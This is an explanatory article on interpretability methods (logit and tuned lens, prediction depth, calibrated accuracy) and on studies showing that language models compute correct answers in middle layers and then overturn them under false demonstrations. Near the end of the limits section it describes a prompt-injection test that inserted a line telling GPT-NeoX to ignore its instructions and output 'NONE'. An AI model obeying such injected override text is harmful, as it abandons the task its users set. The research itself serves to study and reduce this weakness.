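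A now has the highest probability, .67. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) uses this method for multiple-choice questions, applying the softmax only to the logits of the answer letters.

If the final answer is one of the options, comparing only the options instead of the whole vocabulary can lower the first-appearance layer and the prediction depth but never raise them. A token that ranks first in the vocabulary also ranks first among the options, but it can lead the options many layers before it leads the vocabulary. The restricted measure therefore shows when the model favours A over B, while the unrestricted one also requires the model to favour an answer option over every other token.

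Restricting the comparison to A and B also produces a top answer at layers where the lens shows nothing relevant. Suppose the last layer gives A, and every earlier layer gives A or B at random with equal probability. In 15 cases out of 16, A will rank top at least once by layer 4, so the first-appearance layer will be very early. The prediction depth will be very late, on average about one layer before the last, because random results rarely agree for many layers in a row. Noise in the early layers pushes the two measures in opposite directions, so a large gap between them may reflect an unreliable lens rather than a model that changes its answer.

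Gupta and colleagues define the transition layer as the earliest layer at which the top ranks contain only the available options, such as the four letters in a four-way question. The result depends on how the experimenter lists the options. In Llama3-8B, the rule failed to predict the transition that they found by patching, because "neutral", which was not an option, held one of the top two ranks in a sentiment task. In multiple-choice questions, a lower-case letter sometimes took the place of an option.

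### Raw or calibrated accuracy

A model may be biased toward one label regardless of the input. For example, the lens might give True probabilities of .90 and .80 on two prompts whose correct label is True, and .70 and .60 on two whose correct label is False. True is the top label on all four prompts, so raw accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. But the probability of True still separates the two groups perfectly, because it is higher on both true prompts than on either false one.

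Calibrated accuracy corrects for the preference. For two classes, a prediction counts as correct if the correct label's probability is above that label's own median over the dataset. The median for True is .75, which .90 and .80 exceed. The median for False is .25, and the two false prompts have .30 and .40. Calibrated accuracy is therefore 100%. For $N$ prompts $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ from $k$ classes, Halawi and colleagues replace the median with the $\frac{k-1}{k}$ quantile:

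$$\text{CalAcc}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,p_\ell(y_i \mid x_i) > Q_{\frac{k-1}{k}}\big(\{p_\ell(y_i \mid x_j)\}_{j=1}^{N}\big)\Big]$$

where $Q$ is the quantile of that label's probability over all the prompts and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the inequality is true and 0 otherwise.

The median correction assumes that the classes are equally common, which Halawi and colleagues arrange through their sampling. If 80% of the prompts were true, half of all prompts would still fall below the median, so even a perfect ranking would reach only 70% accuracy.

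Calibration removes part of the logit lens's bias. If a lens adds the same amount to the logit of True on every prompt, the order of the prompts and the calibrated accuracy over two labels stay the same, but raw accuracy and prediction depth can change. In the 12-layer example, suppose the median probability of A over a dataset is .45 at every layer. The probability of A is above this median from layer 4 onward, so measuring against the median gives the logit lens the same prediction depth as the tuned lens.

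A drawback of calibration is that accuracy then measures how well the label probabilities separate the classes, rather than what the lens predicts. The median also comes from other prompts that the model does not see. Halawi and colleagues also plotted raw accuracy for GPT-J. The early layers were much noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline, but on most datasets an intermediate layer was still more accurate than the final one when the demonstrations were false. Their result that late layers can reduce accuracy therefore doesn't depend entirely on calibration, although the layer where a gap becomes visible may depend on it.

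### The final output or the truth

The definitions above take $y$ to be the model's own answer, but $y$ can also be the correct answer. Suppose B is correct in the example. Under the logit lens, B ranks top at layers 1 to 4 and again at layers 6 and 7, so the correct answer appears at layer 1 and never settles. The model's answer appears at layer 5 and settles at layer 8.

Agreement with the final output reaches 100% at the last layer by construction, so it cannot show overthinking, in which an intermediate prediction is more accurate than the final one. Halawi and colleagues ask whether late layers make predictions worse, so they need the correct labels. Baldock and colleagues chose the network's own prediction because using the true label would have required a separate rule for the examples the network gets wrong.

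Papers that track the correct answer often leave out examples where it never ranks first. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) records the first layer at which the correct class ranks top, but only for images where this happens at some layer. Changing the model can therefore shift the average layer just by changing which images are included. Gupta and colleagues track the model's own output, but for factual questions they mainly report cases where the model answers correctly, because in other cases it is hard to tell where an answer ends or whether the model is giving one at all.

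*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports the excluded cases. For 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model, it gives the share whose correct next token first ranks top at each layer under the tuned lens. The correct token never ranks top for 53% of tokens. It ranks top at some layer for the other 47%, but the model predicts only 39% correctly at the last layer. The paper calls the measure "first lock-in", although the correct prediction is later lost for about 8% of all tokens, or roughly one in six of those that reach it.

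In text generation, the target can be either the final top prediction or the emitted token. These are the same if the model always outputs its most probable token, but a sampled token may rank lower. A lower-ranked token has no prediction depth in the usual sense because it never settles as the top prediction.

### What an average hides

Most published curves average over many prompts, and a smooth average can come from prompts that each change abruptly. In this invented example with six layers, the answer's probability jumps from .10 to .90 in each of five prompts, but at a different layer each time:

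| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | .10 | .90 | .90 | .90 | .90 | .90 |
| Prompt 2 | .10 | .10 | .90 | .90 | .90 | .90 |
| Prompt 3 | .10 | .10 | .10 | .90 | .90 | .90 |
| Prompt 4 | .10 | .10 | .10 | .10 | .90 | .90 |
| Prompt 5 | .10 | .10 | .10 | .10 | .10 | .90 |
| Average | .10 | .26 | .42 | .58 | .74 | .90 |

The average rises in a straight line, although the model's confidence does not rise this way on any single prompt. Five prompts that all rose gradually through .10, .26, .42, .58, .74 and .90 would give exactly the same average, so the average cannot show whether confidence rises gradually on individual prompts.

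Calculating a layer from the average trajectory also gives a different result from averaging the layers of the individual prompts. The average trajectory reaches 0.9 at layer 6, but the mean exit layer of the five prompts is 4. The average trajectory has no largest jump because it gains 0.16 at every layer, while each prompt has a jump of 0.80.

In *Darkness Visible*, accuracy under the tuned lens rises from 3.5% before the first layer to 39.0% after the last, but the correct token's first appearances are spread over all the layers, with no layer accounting for more than 6.2% of tokens. Similarly, *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* shows the average divergence from the final distribution falling gradually with depth, while individual tokens settle at different layers. The choice between mean and median also matters there, because in five of the six models a small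 group of tokens that settle early pulls the mean settling layer below the median.

A steep rise in the average trajectory is more informative than a gradual one. If the average probability rises by 0.5 at one layer, many of the prompts must have changed at that layer. Kim and colleagues found steep rises in the average trajectories of five models. They also plotted the distribution of prediction depths across individual questions, which directly shows how much the layer varies.

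Averaging across datasets can shift the critical layer abruptly. Suppose a 12-layer model has a 30-point gap between correct and false demonstrations on each of two datasets, but the gap appears at layer 4 on one and layer 10 on the other. The average gap is 15 points from layer 4 and 30 from layer 10, so the half-gap rule, which picks the first layer where the gap reaches half its final value, gives layer 4. If the second dataset's gap were 32 points, the final average would be 31 and the threshold 15.5, so the critical layer would jump to 10. Halawi and colleagues avoid this problem by checking each dataset separately, and in GPT-J they found nearly the same critical layer on all but two datasets.

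## The layer at which false demonstrations change the answer

The half-gap rule comes from a 2023 experiment on imitation by Halawi and colleagues, presented at ICLR in 2024. Language models copy mistakes from their prompts, such as bugs in code they are continuing. They can also classify many texts correctly without demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues therefore suspected that a model given false demonstrations still computes the right answer at some layer and replaces it later. If so, a lens should show the right answer at an intermediate layer.

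The experiments used 14 datasets of short texts, each with a fixed set of labels. The tasks include judging the sentiment of a review, detecting hate speech, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and sorting news by topic. In a toy dataset called Unnatural, the task is to name the category of words such as "onions" and "hockey". The eleven models are GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B, and versions of the first three trained further to follow instructions.

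### One prompt with swapped labels

SST-2 is a dataset of film reviews labeled "Positive" or "Negative". A prompt with correct labels might label "Well-rounded tribute" as "Positive" and "Saw how bad this movie was" as "Negative", then end with "Skip this dreck" and leave the answer blank. The permuted version keeps the same reviews but swaps the labels, so the tribute is "Negative" and the bad movie is "Positive". A full prompt contains up to 40 demonstrations (20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts shorter inputs), all with swapped labels. The correct answer for the last review is still "Negative", but a model that imitates the demonstrations answers "Positive".

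Halawi and colleagues apply the logit lens to the last token's hidden state after each layer and measure calibrated accuracy. When the correct answer is "Negative", a layer counts as correct if the lens gives "Negative" a probability above that label's median at the same layer. They compute each layer's accuracy over 1,000 prompts with incorrectly labeled demonstrations, drawn anew for each prompt, and compare it with the accuracy over another 1,000 prompts with correctly labeled ones.

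In datasets with more than two classes, the false demonstrations replace each label with the next one in a cycle. One prompt from the Unnatural dataset labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport" and then asks about "beet". Because there are three classes, a model that was only confused would answer "animal" about as often as "sport", while a model imitating the demonstrations would prefer "sport". On the nine datasets with more than two classes, GPT-J chose the swapped label more often as the number of demonstrations grew, so the false labels do more than add noise. After 40 demonstrations, it chose the swapped label twice as often as with none.

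### How much accuracy the false labels cost

With 40 demonstrations, permuted labels lower GPT-J's average accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with correct labels. Random labels lower it by 15 points, and an even mix of correct and permuted labels lowers it by 12. When Halawi and colleagues varied the share of false labels from 20% to 80%, the layer-by-layer curves moved smoothly from the all-correct curve toward the all-false one. On most datasets, the gap widens as the prompt gets longer.

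The 28-point gap is between average scores of 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with permuted ones. Six of the 14 datasets have two classes, five have three, and the other three have four, six and fourteen, so random guessing would score 36.8% on average. A model that always followed the swapped labels would score zero. GPT-J's average is close to that of guessing, but the rising share of swapped labels shows that it isn't guessing and instead follows the demonstrations on some prompts but not on others.

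The effect is smaller in the other two models for which Halawi and colleagues give exact figures. Permuted labels lower the score of GPT-NeoX by 16.5 points and that of GPT2-XL by 12.2. Much of the study's detail comes from GPT-J, which has the largest gap of the three.

### Where the two curves separate

With correct demonstrations, accuracy tends to rise with depth. With permuted or random labels, it behaves similarly at first, then diverges and falls. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the gap between the two accuracies reaches half its final value between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Halawi and colleagues place this midpoint at layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, layers 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, and layers 10 to 13 of 44 in the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX-20B.

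The relative depth of the critical layer differs between models. GPT-J's is about halfway through the model, while those of Pythia-6.9B and the tuned GPT-NeoX are in the second quarter or just before it. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B have the same number of layers and nearly the same number of parameters, yet their critical layers are at least four apart, so a researcher can't apply one model's critical layer to another. In Llama-2-7B, the critical layer also varies by dataset within a band of five layers, so a single number can be too precise even for one model.

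The critical layer in GPT-J hardly changes across datasets, which is more surprising than the differences between models. If it marked the point where the model finishes a task, it should come later for recognizing a paraphrase than for recognizing a sports story, which is easier. The agreement suggests that the layer marks a step all the tasks share. This could be the step at which the model starts to use the labels in the demonstrations, as Halawi and colleagues think.

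The shared step could also reflect when the lens becomes able to read an answer. Two accuracy curves can't separate at layers where the lens can't decode an answer in either condition. Halawi and colleagues plotted the total probability the lens assigns to the label words, and the gap in other measures, such as the accuracy of the top prediction over the whole vocabulary, emerges and grows as the model's predictions concentrate on those words. But readability alone doesn't explain the full pattern, because on many datasets accuracy with false labels rises before it falls. The lens was therefore already decoding some information about the right answer before the false labels took effect.

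### Accuracy without the late layers

Reading a model through the logit lens after layer 16 amounts to deleting every later layer, which makes the model more accurate if it overthinks. Halawi and colleagues give these average accuracies over the 14 datasets, each with a standard error of 1.4 to 1.5 points:

| Model | Layers kept | Permuted labels: full model | Permuted labels: late layers removed | Correct labels: full model | Correct labels: late layers removed |
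|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Without its last 12 layers, GPT-J gains 10.3 points on false demonstrations, reaching 47.7%, and loses 1.5 points on correct ones. The gain is about five times the standard error of a difference between two such averages (2.1 points). The gap between the two conditions shrinks from 28.1 to 16.3 points, but 47.7% is still far below the 65.5% that the full model reaches with correct demonstrations. This fits a critical layer of 13 or 14, since the gap should already have passed half its final size by layer 16.

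The gains of 2.7 points for GPT2-XL and 0.9 points for GPT-NeoX are small beside these errors, but the errors may be overstated. They are about what a single dataset of 1,000 prompts would give, whereas an average over 14 such datasets should have an error of only about 0.4 points. Halawi and colleagues may have averaged the errors of the single datasets. With an error of 0.4 points, the gain for GPT2-XL would be well outside the noise, but the gain for GPT-NeoX would not. Even the smaller error covers only the choice of prompts, not the choice of datasets, and another 14 datasets could give different averages.

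GPT-NeoX may also have had its layers removed too late. Its gap is 16.5 points in the full model and 16.1 after layer 32, so nearly all of the damage happens earlier. For their dataset-by-dataset plots, Halawi and colleagues stopped the same model after layer 27, and there it beat the full model on 14 of 16 datasets. (The 16 are the original 14, Unnatural, and a variant of SST-2 with other labels.) They give such a count for all eleven models:

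| Model | Stopped after layer | Datasets on which this beats the full model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 36 of 48 | 13 |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 15 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 27 of 44 | 14 |
| Pythia-410M | 14 of 24 | 11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 13 of 32 | 12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5 of 32 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | 16 of 36 | 11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 of 32 | 16 |
| GPT2-XL, instruction-tuned | 7 of 48 | 12 |
| GPT-J, instruction-tuned | 17 of 28 | 13 |
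| GPT-NeoX-20B, instruction-tuned | 32 of 44 | 11 |

Stopping early helped on more datasets than it hurt for all eleven models, which is better evidence than any one row. Four of the rows are weak evidence on their own, because if stopping early were as likely to hurt as to help on each dataset, it would still help on 11 or more out of 16 about one time in ten. If Halawi and colleagues chose each stopping layer after looking at the accuracies, the counts also somewhat overstate the benefit. They conclude that neither a model's size nor instruction tuning seems to affect overthinking. They also argue that too little training isn't the cause, because Llama-2-7B still did better on every dataset without its last 13 layers. They describe it as their only model trained according to published scaling laws, which match the amount of training text to a model's size.

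The best layer to stop at differs from the critical layer, where the false labels have had half their effect. In Pythia-6.9B, the best stopping layer is layer 5, four layers before the critical layer. In GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, it is a few layers after. Accuracy at any layer depends both on how much of the task the model has done and on how much the false labels have affected it, so the best compromise can be a layer slightly too late to avoid the labels' effect.

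Halawi and colleagues also report some overthinking with correct demonstrations, and say that stopping at the critical layer helps on a majority of datasets in all models. The average changes in the first table (−1.5, −0.5 and +0.5 points) give this little support, though those models were stopped later than the critical layer. Accuracy with correct labels is nearly flat over the last third or so of each model, so the late layers do little to improve classification, and they do some harm when the demonstrations are wrong. By ablating parts of the late layers, Halawi and colleagues traced most of this harm to attention heads rather than MLPs.

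### Whether the model has only learned new labels

A permuted prompt contains no indication that its labels are wrong. Forty reviews with swapped labels could equally define a code in which "Positive" means a bad review. A model that then answers "Positive" to "Skip this dreck" has followed the code but is scored as wrong. On this view, the late layers finish inferring the task from the prompt rather than corrupting an answer.

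Halawi and colleagues tested whether the words used as labels matter by replacing the SST-2 labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", which have no connection with film reviews. If the model only learned which label goes with which kind of review, the layer-by-layer curves should look the same with either pair. The researchers found overthinking with both pairs, but with false demonstrations, the intermediate layers were more accurate than guessing only when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative".

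The comparison shows less than it seems to, because when the labels are letters, the experimenters choose which letter counts as correct, and swapping the letters gives the model an equally good code. The fall in accuracy at the late layers is then only relabelling. This means relabelling can produce the late part of the pattern, but it can't produce the early part, where the lens ranks the true label higher even though every demonstration in the prompt contradicts it. That ranking must come from what the words "Positive" and "Negative" normally mean.

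Other results for SST-2 agree. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 wordings of the prompt, and in ten of them accuracy with false labels rose through the layers before it fell. All ten use "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad" as labels. Four wordings showed no such rise and fall. Two of these use 0 or 5 stars as labels, and the others use yes and no or true and false. The fifteenth, with "liked" and "hated", worked badly even with correct demonstrations. The intermediate layers seem to favour a label early when it describes the review, but not when it only encodes a judgment about it. This pattern isn't general, because several other datasets also use yes and no or true and false, and on nearly all of them GPT-J still did better when stopped at layer 16.

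Random labels answer the objection better because they give the model no code to learn. Similar reviews can be labeled "Positive" in one demonstration and "Negative" in the next. Random labels still lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 points, and Halawi and colleagues again found that intermediate layers were more accurate than the full model. This late loss of accuracy is hard to describe as successful learning.

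The critical layer is the layer at which the labels in the prompt begin to change the answer. When the labels are consistently swapped, the experimenters choose whether to count the final answer as a mistake or as following the prompt, but the critical layer is the same either way.

### Limits of the setting, and newer models

The experiment covers text classification with many demonstrations, which in the main condition are all false in the same way. Halawi and colleagues argue that this is realistic because people also make systematic errors. For example, an inexperienced programmer may use the wrong name for a method throughout a file, which permutes the names in a coding model's prompt. They also ran a preliminary test of prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in the input. They added a line to GPT-NeoX's prompts telling it to ignore its instructions and output "NONE",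 and on eight tasks the model did better when stopped after layer 20 of 44.

The models date from 2019 to 2023. Belrose and colleagues also found overthinking in other models from that period, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. No one seems to have published a rerun of the 14-dataset comparison with permuted labels on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is an open question whether those models have a critical layer in the same sense.

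Newer models still follow false demonstrations. For *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,500 prompts in which someone presents a false theory with worked examples. In one, the force on a moving object supposedly equals its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time. Three examples are followed by a question about the actual average force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The correct answer is 8 newtons, but the false theory gives 24. Of the answers that matched either the theory or the facts, 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 14% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's were factual.

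The relabelling objection is much weaker for these prompts, because the question asks about the real world. Most of the misleading effect also comes from the examples. In the Qwen3 base models, removing them raised the share of factual answers by about 30 points, while removing only the statement of the theory raised it by 7.5. The factual share was slightly lower in the model with 14 billion parameters (24.1%) than in the one with 0.6 billion (27.6%). Li and colleagues also searched layers 24 to 35 of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, for MLP neurons through which the examples favour the false answer. The strongest candidates were in layers 33 to 35. Resetting the selected neurons to their values without the examples shifted the balance slightly towards the factual answer. This locates part of the effect in the late layers, but the search excluded the earlier ones, and a critical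 layer can't be identified without a lens trajectory for the two answers.

*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) also found overthinking on every task it tested. When the context was harmful, a model that stopped early beat the full model on most of the datasets and for a wide range of confidence thresholds. Some of those thresholds reduced accuracy only slightly when the context was helpful. A confidence threshold can stop different inputs at different layers, so these results confirm the benefit of stopping early but don't locate a critical layer.

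*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to the original experiment. Eight demonstrations all carry the label "cat", and the prompt then describes a dog ("barks, fetches sticks"). Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations used both labels equally. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on nearly all prompts at layers 9 to 11 with either set of demonstrations. With the all-"cat" demonstrations, the share of such prompts fell to zero by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

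The curves look like those of GPT-J, but they aren't enough to support the conclusion, because Liu scored only prompts about dogs. A lens biased toward the word "dog" at layers 9 to 11 would score 100% there even without any information about the animal. Accuracy with balanced demonstrations also fell, from nearly 100% to 49%, which gives some reason to suspect such a bias. Liu argues that a bias in the lens would affect both conditions equally. That supports the comparison between the conditions, but not the claim that the model had the right answer in the middle layers. Scoring prompts about cats as well, or measuring each label against its own median as Halawi and colleagues do, would distinguish a biased lens from a model that had the right answer.

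Here too, the layer identified depends on the rule used to choose it. The first statistically reliable difference between Liu's two conditions is at layer 3, but the visible fall in accuracy comes after layer 11. Liu also copied attention activations from runs with balanced demonstrations into runs with one-sided ones. Copying them at layers 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15 together recovered 89% of the lost probability of the right answer. Three of those layers come before the fall, so the demonstrations were probably already affecting the model while the lens still showed no difference in accuracy.

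In Liu's experiments with nonsense labels, the demonstrations used the words "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb" in no consistent way. Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The models had no mapping to learn and no single label to copy, but they still took their answers from the words in the label position. Some of the effect of false demonstrations may therefore come from which labels appear, regardless of which text each label is paired with. Halawi and colleagues' design is better for isolating the effect of falsehood, because its correct and permuted prompts contain the same labels.

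A different pattern appears when the model can't do the task without its demonstrations. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used puzzles in which a model has to infer an arithmetic operation or the meaning of invented words from a few examples. Making just one example wrong lowered accuracy in four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right to a wrong answer on the arithmetic puzzles, the new answer followed the false example's operation 81% of the time.

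Jiao and colleagues then asked the models to name the operation and read the layers with the logit lens. Neither the correct nor the false operation had any noticeable probability until the late layers, where both rose together. At the latest layer they list, the correct operation had a probability of .39 and the false one .22, compared with .53 and zero when all the examples were correct. On average, the correct operation was more probable than the false one at every layer where either had more than a trace of probability, so the averages don't show later layers displacing a correct answer. That could still have happened on individual prompts.

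The half-gap rule can still return a layer for these figures if the probability of the correct operation replaces accuracy. The gap between clean and corrupted prompts first reaches half its final size where that probability is .23 for clean prompts and .15 for corrupted ones. This is only two listed layers after the probability for clean prompts first exceeds .01, so a critical layer found this way would mark little more than the point where an answer first becomes readable through the lens.

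Without demonstrations, the models do no better than chance on either kind of puzzle, so false demonstrations have no earlier answer to change. This probably explains why the results differ from those on film reviews, where a model can classify "Skip this dreck" as negative without any demonstrations. GPT-J's intermediate layers reflect this ability as long as the label words themselves mean good and bad.

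## What the late layers do after the critical layer

Attention heads and MLPs could each cause the fall in accuracy after the critical layer. A late head can copy information from the demonstrations to the last position, where the model predicts the label, while an MLP can only transform what heads have already brought there. Halawi and colleagues removed the late heads and the late MLPs separately to see which causes the fall.

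### Removing late heads or late MLPs

They set the output of every late head, or of every late MLP, to zero and left the rest of the model running. These are the average accuracies over the 14 datasets:

| Model | Removal starts after layer | Permuted labels: full model | No late heads | No late MLPs | Correct labels: full model | No late heads | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 65.5% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
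| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 54.2% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.7% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads raises accuracy with permuted labels by 10.2 points, nearly as much as removing the entire late layers (10.3 points). Removing only the late MLPs raises it by about half a point. In GPT2-XL, removing the late heads raises accuracy slightly more than removing the entire layers.

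Neither removal helps GPT-NeoX with permuted labels, and removing the late MLPs lowers its score by 4.9 points with correct labels. Heads may still be responsible for the gap in this model, but they would be in earlier layers, because nearly all of the gap is already present at layer 32, where the removal starts.

The late heads account for less than half of the effect even in GPT-J. Removing them shrinks the gap between correct and permuted labels from 28.1 to 16.9 points. Since only heads move information between positions, the information behind the remaining 16.9 points must have reached the last position by layer 16.

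### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that copy false labels. They started from induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) identified as a mechanism for continuing patterns. If a text contains "A B" and "A" later reappears, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and makes it more likely as the next token. To find such heads, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) feeds a model 1,000 common tokens twice in a row. A head's induction score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

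A classification prompt rarely repeats an input exactly, so Halawi and colleagues required only that the two inputs belong to the same class. A false induction head has three properties: it attends to the labels of earlier demonstrations, it prefers labels that follow inputs of the same class as the current one, and it makes those labels more likely. The prefix-matching score measures the first two. With $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ for the attention that head $h$ pays from the final input $x$ to the label $y_i$ of demonstration $i$, and $K$ for the number of labels, it is

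$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\ \text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\ \text{other class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

Take an invented prompt in the style of the toy dataset, with two demonstrations from each of three classes. "Tomato" and "garlic" have the false label "sport", "hockey" and "tennis" have "animal", and "horse" and "dog" have "plant". The final input is "beet". Three heads might divide their attention like this, with the rest going to other tokens:

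| Head | Labels of "tomato" and "garlic" | Labels of the other four | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows labels of the same class | .30 each | .05 each | .60 − ½ × .20 = .50 |
| Follows all labels equally | .15 each | .15 each | .30 − ½ × .60 = 0 |
| Follows the words "tomato" and "garlic" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first head can tell the model that things like beets get the label "sport".

In every model, the scores are low in the early layers and rise around the critical layer. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model only begins to encode whether a demonstration is correct at about this depth. A head in layer 20 reads the other positions as they enter that layer, so it can't use information added to them later.

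However, the score doesn't depend on whether a label is true. With correct demonstrations, the first head in the table would attend to the same places and copy "plant" for "beet". The heads could therefore be ordinary copying heads that match inputs by class, using the resemblance between a beet and a tomato without any information that "sport" is the wrong label.

### Removing five heads

To test whether these heads matter, Halawi and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. They selected the heads using only the toy dataset, then measured accuracy on all 14 datasets. The gap between correct and permuted labels shrank by 38.9% on average, while accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. On Financial Phrasebank, which contains sentences from financial news, the gap shrank by 32.6%, so the heads that copy labels for vegetables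 and sports in the toy dataset evidently also copy labels for quite different texts.

Removing all 192 heads in the last 12 layers shrinks GPT-J's average gap by 40%. This isn't strictly comparable with the figure for removing five heads, which averages the reductions on single datasets. Still, those five heads seem to account for most of what the late heads contribute. On the toy dataset, removing the 15, 35 or 75 top-scoring heads helped even more.

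Removing five randomly chosen heads barely improved accuracy with false demonstrations, so it is unlikely that removing just any small set of heads would work. This control is noisy on individual datasets, though. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases, removing random heads closed 23% of the gap. When half of the labels were false, removing random heads widened the gap by 16.5% on average, but almost all of that increase comes from one dataset where the gap more than tripled. The gap can grow by such a large percentage only if it was tiny to begin with, and the average gives that dataset as much weight as any other.

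Halawi and colleagues checked the third property by applying the logit lens to each head's output instead of the whole hidden state. On the toy dataset, the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the mean difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The five heads clearly push towards the false label, but the 6.5 doesn't measure how far they move the model's final logits. The lens normalizes each head's output to a standard size before the unembedding, however small that output is compared with the rest of the residual stream.

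### What zeroing a head can hide

Removing the five heads leaves more than 60% of the gap. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the components responsible, or that zeroing the heads may have caused damage of its own. Suppose a head adds between 3 and 5 along some direction on every prompt, and the later layers have adapted to a value of about 4. Setting the output to zero removes both the variation between prompts, which carries the information, and a constant that the later layers depend on, while setting it to the average of 4 removes only the variation. Halawi and colleagues recommend using the average in future work, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* uses both kinds of ablation. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) adds a narrower intervention, which blocks a head's attention to matching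 tokens without disabling the rest of the head.

Zeroing a head can also make it look less important than it is. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* warns that the effect of removing several heads is not the sum of their separate effects, because a later component that uses two heads may work nearly as well with one.

Liu's experiment with one-sided demonstrations shows how much the result depends on how heads are changed. When the demonstrations have only "cat" labels, Pythia-1B gives "dog" a probability of .048 for a description of a dog, compared with .443 when they have both labels. The model has 16 layers, numbered from 0, with eight heads each. Liu replaced the outputs of four heads in layers 7, 8 and 10 with their outputs from a balanced prompt, which recovered 87.6% of the lost probability. But when Liu zeroed the heads that seemed to favour "cat" most, including the most effective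 of those four, the probability of "dog" stayed near zero and accuracy on balanced prompts fell. A researcher who had only the zeroing result would conclude that these heads don't cause the error.

The patching result also needs careful interpretation. A balanced prompt contains the label "dog", so the output of a head that copies labels will include some evidence for "dog". Patching that output into the other run may therefore add this evidence as well as remove evidence for "cat". Patching eight heads gave a recovery of 130%, which is hard to explain if patching only undid harm. Liu describes the heads as general promoters of labels, which fits both results.

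Liu's patching results and the GPT-J ablations point to the same part of the model. Replacing the attention output at layers 7, 10 and 11 together recovered 98.4% of the lost probability, while replacing the MLP output recovered 6% at layer 7 and nothing at layer 11. The most effective single layer was layer 7, in the middle of the model.

### Late MLPs in newer models

Two 2026 studies find late MLPs involved. One is the search by Li, Liu and colleagues for late neurons in Qwen3-4B through which worked examples favour a false theory. They picked the neurons on 486 theories and tested them on another 209, measuring how far the true answer's logit rose relative to the false one's when they reset the neurons to their values without the examples:

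| Neurons reset | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| 5 | +0.024 |
| 20 | +0.047 |
| 50 | +0.069 |

Random neurons from the same layers changed it by about 0.02 at most. But even the largest effect improves the odds of the true answer by only 7%. The result for 20 neurons has a standard error of 0.035, so chance could explain it. Li and colleagues describe the pathway as partly concentrated and don't claim that these neurons are the only cause. The search also left out attention heads, which must bring the effect of the examples to the last position before any of these neurons can respond to it.

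*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied character counting, where the errors don't come from false labels. Across about 100 samples, the logit lens showed later layers increasingly lowering the correct count relative to wrong ones. Almost all of the effect came from the last layer's MLP, which removed about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability mass. The evidence that earlier layers encoded the correct count comes from probes, which Halawi and colleagues consider too easy a test. Late suppression may be common, but these results don't suggest that the same component causes it in every task.

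### Images overruled by text

A multimodal model takes images as well as text. If a picture shows a red car and the accompanying text describes it as blue, many such models answer "blue". Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, built 5,969 questions, each with one text that fits the image and one that contradicts it. For each model, they analysed only the questions it answered correctly in all five trials with the fitting text, so its errors with the contradictory text are unlikely to come from a failure to recognise what the image shows.

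At each layer they read the probabilities of the answer in the image and the answer in the text, and took the logarithm of their ratio:

$$\text{MDR}_\ell = \log\frac{p_\ell(\text{image answer})}{p_\ell(\text{text answer})}$$

When LLaVA-1.6-7B wrongly followed the text, the average ratio was positive through the early and middle layers and turned negative in the late layers. The curve resembles GPT-J's with false film-review labels, since the answer supported by the image is ahead in the middle layers and then falls behind.

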